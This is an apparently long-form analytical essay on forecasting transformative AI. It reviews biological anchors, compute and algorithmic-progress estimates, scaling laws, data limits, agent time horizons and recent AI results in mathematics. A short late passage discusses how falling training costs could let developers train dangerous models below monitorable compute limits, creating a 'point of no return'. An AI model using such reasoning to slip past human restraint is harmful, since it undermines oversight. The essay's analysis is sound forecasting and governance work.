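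A change as large as the industrial revolution is hard to measure, so Cotra used a more specific event. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview (Filan 2021), she described software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She pictured a single trained model with many copies at work across the economy, but didn't insist that it would happen this way. Several specialised models might have the same effect sooner, and a shortage of data or training environments might cause delays even after the computation became affordable. But one can try to estimate the computation needed to train a single model.

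Earlier forecasters, such as Ray Kurzweil, had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap, and mostly arrived at dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the computation needed. A computer that could run the brain's software is of little use without the software, which machine learning developers get by training, or running the system an enormous number of times.

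### The brain's computing power

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge by studying an old steel one. A builder might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

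Carlsmith relied most on counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. He thought each neuron probably fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives the same range across all neurons. Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within this range too, and that the brain's other signalling is mostly too slow or imprecise to add much.

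He also tried scaling up from the retina. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain. An older estimate, based on the assumption that the retina only detects edges and motion, suggests 10^12 to 10^15. These ranges don't overlap, so the retina is weak evidence. A third method used the brain's energy consumption and the physical limits on efficient computing to set an upper bound, and a fourth was based on how much information the brain's cells can send one another.

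Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. In 2020, ten graphics chips costing about $10,000 each could together reach a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. By this estimate, the hardware to run a brain-sized model was already cheap, and nearly all the difficulty was in training it.

### Six biological anchors

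Cotra didn't know which biological process training would most resemble, so she considered six possibilities, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a child does. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by that age, which is the figure Cotra gave Filan. Epoch AI's summary of her model instead starts from 10^27 and gives a median of 10^28 after adjustments. The discrepancy has little effect on the result because Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%. Existing models needed far more practice than people to learn the same task, and she saw no sign that this was about to change.

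At the other extreme, the evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the whole evolutionary search that produced the human brain, which would take about 10^41 FLOP.

Three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra started with the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second and took off about one order of magnitude, because a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a person can. She then added about two, because people's designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail. The result is a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. A model of that size has a certain number of parameters, and past experiments suggest how many training examples it takes to set them. The cost of training is then:

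training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

The last term is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model can be scored after each word, while a StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. An animal may live for years before it reproduces, if it does at all. Cotra's medians imply roughly 10^14 training examples. If each takes one second, training takes 10^30 FLOP. If each takes an eight-hour working day, training takes about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in her forecasting model and divided the possibilities into three ranges.

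The genome anchor uses a model that does as much computation as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child's learning up to adulthood | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 second to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A genome-sized set of parameters, with years per example | 10^33 | 10% |
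| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of about 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the model, although equal weights gave a similar median. She also gave less weight to very low requirements, reasoning that somebody would already have built a transformative model if it cost only a million dollars. People with short timelines complained that this counted against their view before they had argued for it.

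### When developers could afford it

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would start at about $1 billion in 2025 and double roughly every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years.

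Together these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The early probabilities depended heavily on spending. When she raised the starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion during the interview, the chance within five years rose from 3% to 10%.

Cotra was least confident about algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match a well-known 2012 program, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for something that doesn't yet exist. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" when she chose the point at which progress in algorithms would run out.

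### Why the argument is about 10^35

The table shows roughly why Cotra's median fell near 10^35 FLOP. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 30% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor adds another 15%. That puts 45% of the distribution below about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so the median is a little higher. This ignores the overlap between the anchors, but it comes close to her result.

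Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Cotra's answer was therefore about 50%. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo gave 90%. His own reasoning pointed to 99%, but he lowered the figure to allow for other people's views and for problems he hadn't thought of. He calculated that moving from 50% to 80% would bring the median date forward from around 2050 to around 2040.

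Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms together imply that the effective computation available grows about 2.5 times a year after 2025, or four orders of magnitude per decade. Moving the median date ten years earlier is therefore equivalent to lowering the median requirement from 10^35 to about 10^31 FLOP. Someone slightly more confident than Cotra that 10^35 FLOP is enough, but doubtful that much less would be, has no reason to expect transformative AI much earlier than she did.

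Kokotajlo later wrote that timelines depend less on whether scaling keeps working through all twelve extra orders of magnitude than on whether it works through the first six, because developers will reach those first. He saw perhaps a 20% chance that the improvement from scale would level off within those six.

### The budget at the end of 2026

Grok 4's training run, the largest known, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 3.2 orders of magnitude (about 1,600 times) more than GPT-3's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute among the five largest language models of each period has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. That is more than the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. The newest model doesn't always use the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains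 that OpenAI was short of time and found it quicker to give a smaller model more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training.

Existing hardware already allows larger training runs. The biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in training. If it ran for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's total. At that speed, it would take more than five million years to perform 10^35 FLOP.

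Fivefold annual growth in the largest training runs will also be hard to keep up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so training runs can keep growing fivefold only if they use a bigger share of the world's chips or last longer, and neither trend can continue for very long. Better algorithms will have to supply much of the remaining growth.

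Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year (95% confidence interval about 1.8 to 6.3). The price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware, fell at a similar rate of 3.2 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one measure of capability, gives a central estimate of 6 times a year. For the models with the best algorithms, its estimate is 9, with a range from 3 to 40. The higher numbers probably include some of the benefit of better data and reinforcement learning, which a measure of text prediction would miss.

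The effect of these differences becomes clear when they compound over the six and a half years since GPT-3. For a run the size of Grok 4's that uses the methods of late 2026, the sums are:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total gain since GPT-3 | Effective compute in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude short of 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 600 times | 3 × 10^29 | 5.5 |
| 6 times | 110,000 times | 6 × 10^31 | 3.2 |
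| 9 times | 1.6 million times | 8 × 10^32 | 2.1 |

Even by the first row's estimate, developers have gained six orders of magnitude in effective compute since GPT-3, about half of it from algorithms. If these estimates are right, developers have already covered the part of the range that Kokotajlo thought mattered most, and AI is still improving. Future growth could also be fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from larger investment and 3 from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year.

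Cotra expected much slower growth. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the accuracy of her model and of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it. The models predicted that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, but they predicted that algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and the actual factor was 3. Over five years, that difference alone compounds to a factor of about 65. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

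Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's error to the image-recognition study, arguing that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task. That may be part of the explanation, but a later estimate for the same kind of task has the required computation halving every 9 months rather than 16, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. Cotra may have had too little data, and then made the error worse by assuming even slower progress for a transformative model.

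### Gains that appear only at large scale

Adding up algorithmic gains this way assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the well-known algorithmic improvements from a small model, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and they estimated that others they couldn't test would give less than another tenfold. Their estimate of the total gain is therefore under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 estimated in an earlier study.

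Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as models grow. The biggest was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together they made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

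A comparison with 10^35 FLOP that counts algorithmic progress from 2020 shouldn't include the Transformer's growing advantage over older networks, because the Transformer dates from 2017. Without the Transformer, less than a tenfold gain remains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. If algorithms had improved only tenfold since 2020, a run the size of Grok 4's would have an effective compute of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude short of 10^35.

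That is probably too pessimistic. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion, so the results for large budgets are long extrapolations. The reconstruction also stops in 2023. More recently, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used about half as much compute as GPT-3's. The methods of 2020 would surely have needed at least as much compute as DeepSeek to reach that level, so the gain since then is at least fiftyfold at this scale, and probably much more.

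Effective compute at the end of 2026 is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A range of 10^29 to 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms seems reasonable, and the higher values are more likely if broad test scores are a better guide to effective compute than text prediction is. A forecaster who gives a single figure without saying how it was measured leaves out most of this uncertainty.

Better algorithms could also shorten the period in which people are able to restrain AI. Governments can monitor large data centres fairly easily, and many proposals for limiting dangerous training depend on this. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as dangerous models take less compute to train, officials would have to keep lowering the compute limit, until developers could train such models on clusters too small to monitor. It cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for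 a given model by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A thousandfold reduction would take a little over six years at the slowest of these rates and about 20 months at the fastest. If restraint depends on controlling chips, algorithmic progress could therefore bring about a point of no return even if the largest training runs stopped growing.

### What biological anchors can establish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Such a change doesn't show up as a steady improvement in efficiency. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but by 1920 many people could.

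Cotra accepted part of this criticism. She told Filan that someone could have made much the same calculation in 1960, because the basic facts about the brain and learning were already available. That person would have estimated about the same requirement, despite the 60 years of work on algorithms still to come. To address this, Cotra made her distribution wide enough that ten years of progress either way would make little difference.

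So far, AI has developed more as Cotra expected. Companies have made progress mostly by adding compute and improving familiar methods, and nothing as disruptive as Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind has replaced those methods. But Yudkowsky was closer on the dates. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for something faster and probably find it. This argument doesn't depend on which method they find, and Cotra's model has no good way to include it.

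Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, offered a more modest defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. If a brute-force method would work with a certain amount of computation, then the most efficient method needs no more than that, and it might need far less. Epoch AI likewise describes the computation needed to train one enormous model as a "soft upper bound".

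The bound is soft because nobody has shown that the brute-force method would work. A developer with 10^37 FLOP might still have no way to provide trillions of training examples that each last for months. Even so, the anchors are best used to set this bound. They are evidence against being confident that transformative AI needs far more computation than people will ever have, but they do little to support a claim that it will take until 2050.

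### From computation to results

The LessWrong reviewer's complaint that Kokotajlo described the inputs to each programme but not the outputs also applies to Cotra's anchors. In the last stage of Amp(GPT-7), 50,000 bureaucracies of model calls compete over 50,000 generations, and each makes 100 million calls per generation. The reviewer calculated that with GPT-3's budget, researchers could have run about 1,600 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, at 10,000 calls each. Although these numbers sound large, nobody knows whether either run would be enough to produce anything useful.

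Grok 4 is a real example of the same gap, since the size of its training run was a poor guide to what it could do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's algorithms were behind those of its rivals.

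Anyone who proposes a high-compute route should therefore show that a result that matters, such as the length of the engineering jobs a system can finish, has improved as researchers added compute over a measured range. They should then say how much more improvement the route needs, how far beyond the measurements that lies, and what else the route needs besides compute, such as data or physical experiments. A point of no return may require less improvement than an economic transformation.

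Cotra suggested testing the horizon length by training a model on a puzzle game whose levels take good players an hour and give no feedback until they are solved. If training took about as much computation as hour-long examples should require, the medium-horizon anchor would look more plausible. Much less computation would favor the short-horizon anchor, whose median estimate is more than two orders of magnitude lower.

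Nobody has settled the matter with that particular game, but AI systems can now finish many jobs that take people hours. This is evidence for the anchor based on seconds, although Astral Codex Ten concludes that it rules that anchor out. Horizon length is how long each training example has to be, not how long a job the finished model can do. The effective compute used to train these systems was probably well below the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which suggests that models can learn long tasks with less compute than Cotra feared. This doesn't show that they can learn every task a transformative model would need, since software tasks provide unusually quick and reliable feedback.

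Some routes have much more evidence of this kind than others. Researchers have measured language models over many orders of magnitude, but nobody has run a simulation of evolution anywhere near the size of Crystal Nights.

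## Assessing larger language models working in teams

Researchers have measured how performance improves with added computation more thoroughly for language models than for any other kind of AI. In Kokotajlo's version of this route, Amp(GPT-7), developers use about half the computation to train one enormous model and the other half to arrange copies of it into organisations and keep the organisations that work best. "Amp" is short for amplification, the idea that many calls to a model can together do what a single call can't.

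### From one model to 50,000 organisations

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, GPT-7 has 10^17 parameters, nearly six orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and learns from 10^17 data points of video, audio and text. A common rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × data points

GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and was trained on about 3 × 10^11 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rule gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches the known figure. For GPT-7, it gives 6 × 10^34 FLOP, a little over half of Kokotajlo's limit.

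The public then writes a library of functions. Some are prompts that get the model to do one small job, such as splitting a vague question into specific ones, picking the most plausible item from a list, or scoring a text for accuracy. Others search the web, click on a link, or make a new copy of GPT-7 and train it further on chosen data. Developers also train GPT-7 on the library so it can use the functions and write new ones.

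Functions can call other functions. Kokotajlo's example is a fact-checker that splits an article into paragraphs, extracts the factual claims, writes a search query for each one and compares the results with the claim. A function that writes articles can call the fact-checker before it finishes. Kokotajlo calls a large assembly of such functions a bureaucracy. The most ambitious one would run continuously, taking in news, writing notes to itself, making plans and carrying them out. A text file passed from step to step would state its goals.

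In the last stage, developers build 50,000 different bureaucracies, connect them to the internet and let each make 100 million calls. They copy and vary the most successful ones and repeat the process for 50,000 generations, which takes 2.5 × 10^17 calls in total. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training uses, so GPT-7 needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP for each token. If a call handles one token, this stage takes 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the whole programme takes 1.1 × 10^35.

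One token per call is much too low. A call that reads a page and writes a paragraph processes perhaps a thousand, which would raise the compute needed for the contest to 5 × 10^37 FLOP. With the original amount of compute, developers could run about 50 generations instead of 50,000.

Time is also a problem. Kokotajlo treats each call as one subjective second, so 100 million calls in a row amount to about three years of work. If a call really took a second, 50,000 generations would last more than 150,000 years. The Compute Fairy's faster machines solve this, but real companies get most of their extra computation by buying more chips. That lets them run more bureaucracies at once but does little to shorten a long chain of steps. Anyone building something like Amp(GPT-7) therefore has to learn far more from each trial than they would in Kokotajlo's contest.

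### What scaling laws predict

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the model's size, the amount of data or the computation.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that each tenfold increase in efficiently used computation cut the loss by about 11%. GPT-7's training takes 11.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3's, so this law predicts that its loss will be about 27% of GPT-3's, close to the quarter that Kokotajlo expected.

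Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind changed the picture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more data.

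| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| GPT-7 | 10^17 | 10^17 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 1.70 |

According to the 2020 work, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2 times, with roughly 20 tokens of data per parameter. By this formula, GPT-3 had too little data for its size. Hoffmann's team tested the formula by training Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better on most tests and cost much less to run.

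GPT-7, with one data point per parameter, is therefore too big for its data. The same 6 × 10^34 FLOP would be better used to train a model with about 2 × 10^16 parameters on 4.5 × 10^17 tokens. That model would cost less than a quarter as much per call, which matters because the programme spends half its budget on calls.

The formula also lowers the predicted gain. It puts GPT-7's loss only 15% below GPT-3's, because most of the loss is a floor that neither model can get below, though the part above the floor shrinks by a factor of 40. Neither number measures how capable GPT-7 would be. The prediction is also only a rough guide, because the constants come from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, millions of times smaller than GPT-7, and researchers at Epoch AI later got noticeably different constants from the same data.

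### Too little human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. GPT-7 needs more than 300 times the central estimate. Developers can train on the same text several times, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text. GPT-7 would still need about 80 times as much data as four passes provide. Kokotajlo planned to use video and audio as well, but nobody has shown that a data point of video teaches a model as much about reasoning as a data point of text.

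According to the formula, though, the shortage would raise GPT-7's loss only slightly. With 1.2 quadrillion training tokens, which is four passes through the existing stock, its predicted loss is 1.715 instead of 1.698, which preserves about 94% of the improvement over GPT-3. But OpenAI's recent results suggest that the last few hundredths of loss may matter a lot.

Developers have also learned to choose and clean their data better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and tested the resulting models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000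 times less than GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements to models help mainly at large scale, so the experiment may understate the contribution of better models. It is still evidence that developers can get more learning from the same stock of text.

Reinforcement learning provides another source of training data. A model can try a mathematics problem thousands of times while a program marks the answers, and developers can train it on the successful attempts. The supply of data then depends on good problems and reliable marking, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in fields such as diplomacy. The data shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone could train GPT-7 as Kokotajlo described it, but a weak reason to expect language models to stop improving soon.

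### Whether lower loss brings new abilities

Another objection is that loss is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy. A model might reduce its loss by getting slightly better at punctuation and boilerplate, without getting any better at planning. No formula predicts which abilities will appear at which loss. Yudkowsky made this point about OpenAI's figures, in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

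In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss, which he called log-perplexity, of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity expresses this loss as a number of equally likely options, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報, 2026) gives 0.732 for a model that OpenAI has not released. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from 2.7 options per token to 2.1.

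Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If computation and efficiency had grown at a steady rate, the decline should have slowed. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI must therefore have increased its computation, its efficiency or both unusually quickly.

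The cause may be fairly ordinary. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research and computing power at once. If so, the pace should drop when the backlog runs out. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions measurement problems. The sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to guess, which can raise a model's loss even if the model is no worse. That might hide some earlier progress, but it would not explain a steep fall almost two years later.

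The years before 2026 provide more evidence about capabilities. Loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The two had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time reasoning models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools.

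Abilities grew while loss stood still, which is the reverse of the sceptics' worry that loss could fall without abilities growing. Loss is now falling too, and overfeed.news cites OpenAI's observation that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take nearly two and a half years.

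Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's figures as confirming that text prediction still improves with further training. This counts against gains from scale levelling off within the first six orders of magnitude, which Kokotajlo thought about 20% likely. But nobody derived a link between 0.70 and any particular ability in advance, so Pachocki's expectation is an informed guess.

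### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. An organisation of models is meant to overcome this by checking its work. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the model then corrects them, the error rate per step drops to 0.1% and the job's success rate rises to about 90%.

A checker can catch the worker's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Two copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so the second may approve the first's mistakes. A program that runs tests on code or verifies each line of a proof doesn't have this weakness. Amp(GPT-7) should therefore work best where something other than a language model can check the answer.

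METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long it takes a person. It then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is slightly more than a threefold increase each year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at that point at four to four and a half months. METR published its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the report's main result as about one human working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

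A 50% success rate is too low for most employers. Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about a year, down from his earlier requirement of three years. Going from 13 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over seven doublings, or 26 months at the most recent rate. Lifland and colleagues now expect faster progress, because AI is speeding up the laboratories that develop it.

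The tasks may also be unrepresentative. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI performance on real work would lag by about 18 months if it improved at the same rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

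Models have particular trouble with tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Claude Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than an earlier Claude model on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

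Adding more checkers might not help an organisation that has picked the wrong goal, because it can carry out every step correctly and still produce something useless. The objection about accumulating errors is therefore now much weaker for programming and mathematics, but the evidence still supports it for work that depends on judgment.

### What teams of agents have done in mathematics

Mathematics suits an organisation of models because software can check a proof written in a formal language. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which number theorists use to study how numbers factorise. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents did the work with an internal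 version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems. This is close to the structure Kokotajlo imagined, with a person supplying some of the direction.

People contributed less to a result from the previous month. Khanna, Putterman and Song found a method for computing minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the lowest possible total weight. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. The researchers checked, simplified and explained those ideas.

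These results show that a system trained to predict human text can do more than reproduce what people already know, contrary to an old objection. They are weaker evidence about organisations, because the second result is credited to a model and not to any particular arrangement of agents. DeepMind has also not shown how far a single Gemini agent would have got with the same amount of computation, which would show how much of the achievement came from the team.

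### How much of the programme exists

Most of Kokotajlo's functions are now ordinary features of commercial products. Models can search the web, operate computers, write and run programs, and call and manage other models. Willison (2026) quotes a review by Theo Browne, a software developer, who found that GPT-6.2 Astra could bring in many subagents on a long task and manage them well. Browne had asked it to make a new level for a computer game, but two hours later it stopped to ask which of two video files one of its reviewers was writing to, a question no user could have answered.

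The model at the centre is far smaller than GPT-7. Grok 4's training run used about 1/120,000,000 of the compute GPT-7 would need, though better algorithms make up much of the difference. If effective compute has reached 10^29 to 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms, that is between 1/600,000 and 1/600 of GPT-7's training compute.

No company is known to have run anything like the contest between 50,000 bureaucracies. Reinforcement learning now serves part of the same purpose, but it adjusts the model's parameters instead of choosing between organisations. A small contest would take relatively little compute. If a model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and each trial takes ten million tokens, a hundred organisations competing for a hundred generations would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of what it took to train GPT-3.

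Judging the results could be the harder part. If a person needed an hour to assess each of the 10,000 trials, they would need about five years of full-time work to finish. Automatic scoring avoids this work for code and proofs, but another model would probably have to judge a business plan or a research strategy, and it would have the same weaknesses in judgment as the models it was assessing.

Developers have built the functions, the division of labour and a much smaller version of the model, using a small fraction of the planned computation. The resulting system already makes original discoveries. This is good evidence that some version of the route could be transformative with less than 10^35 FLOP. The main doubt is whether success on checkable problems will carry over to deciding what is worth doing.

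### Which points of no return it could cause

Entrenchment requires the least further progress, because organisations of models only have to do routine work cheaply. Current systems are most capable at office work that is easy to check, which is also the easiest work to hand over to them. Society does not yet depend on AI so heavily that governments would be unable to restrict it after an accident.

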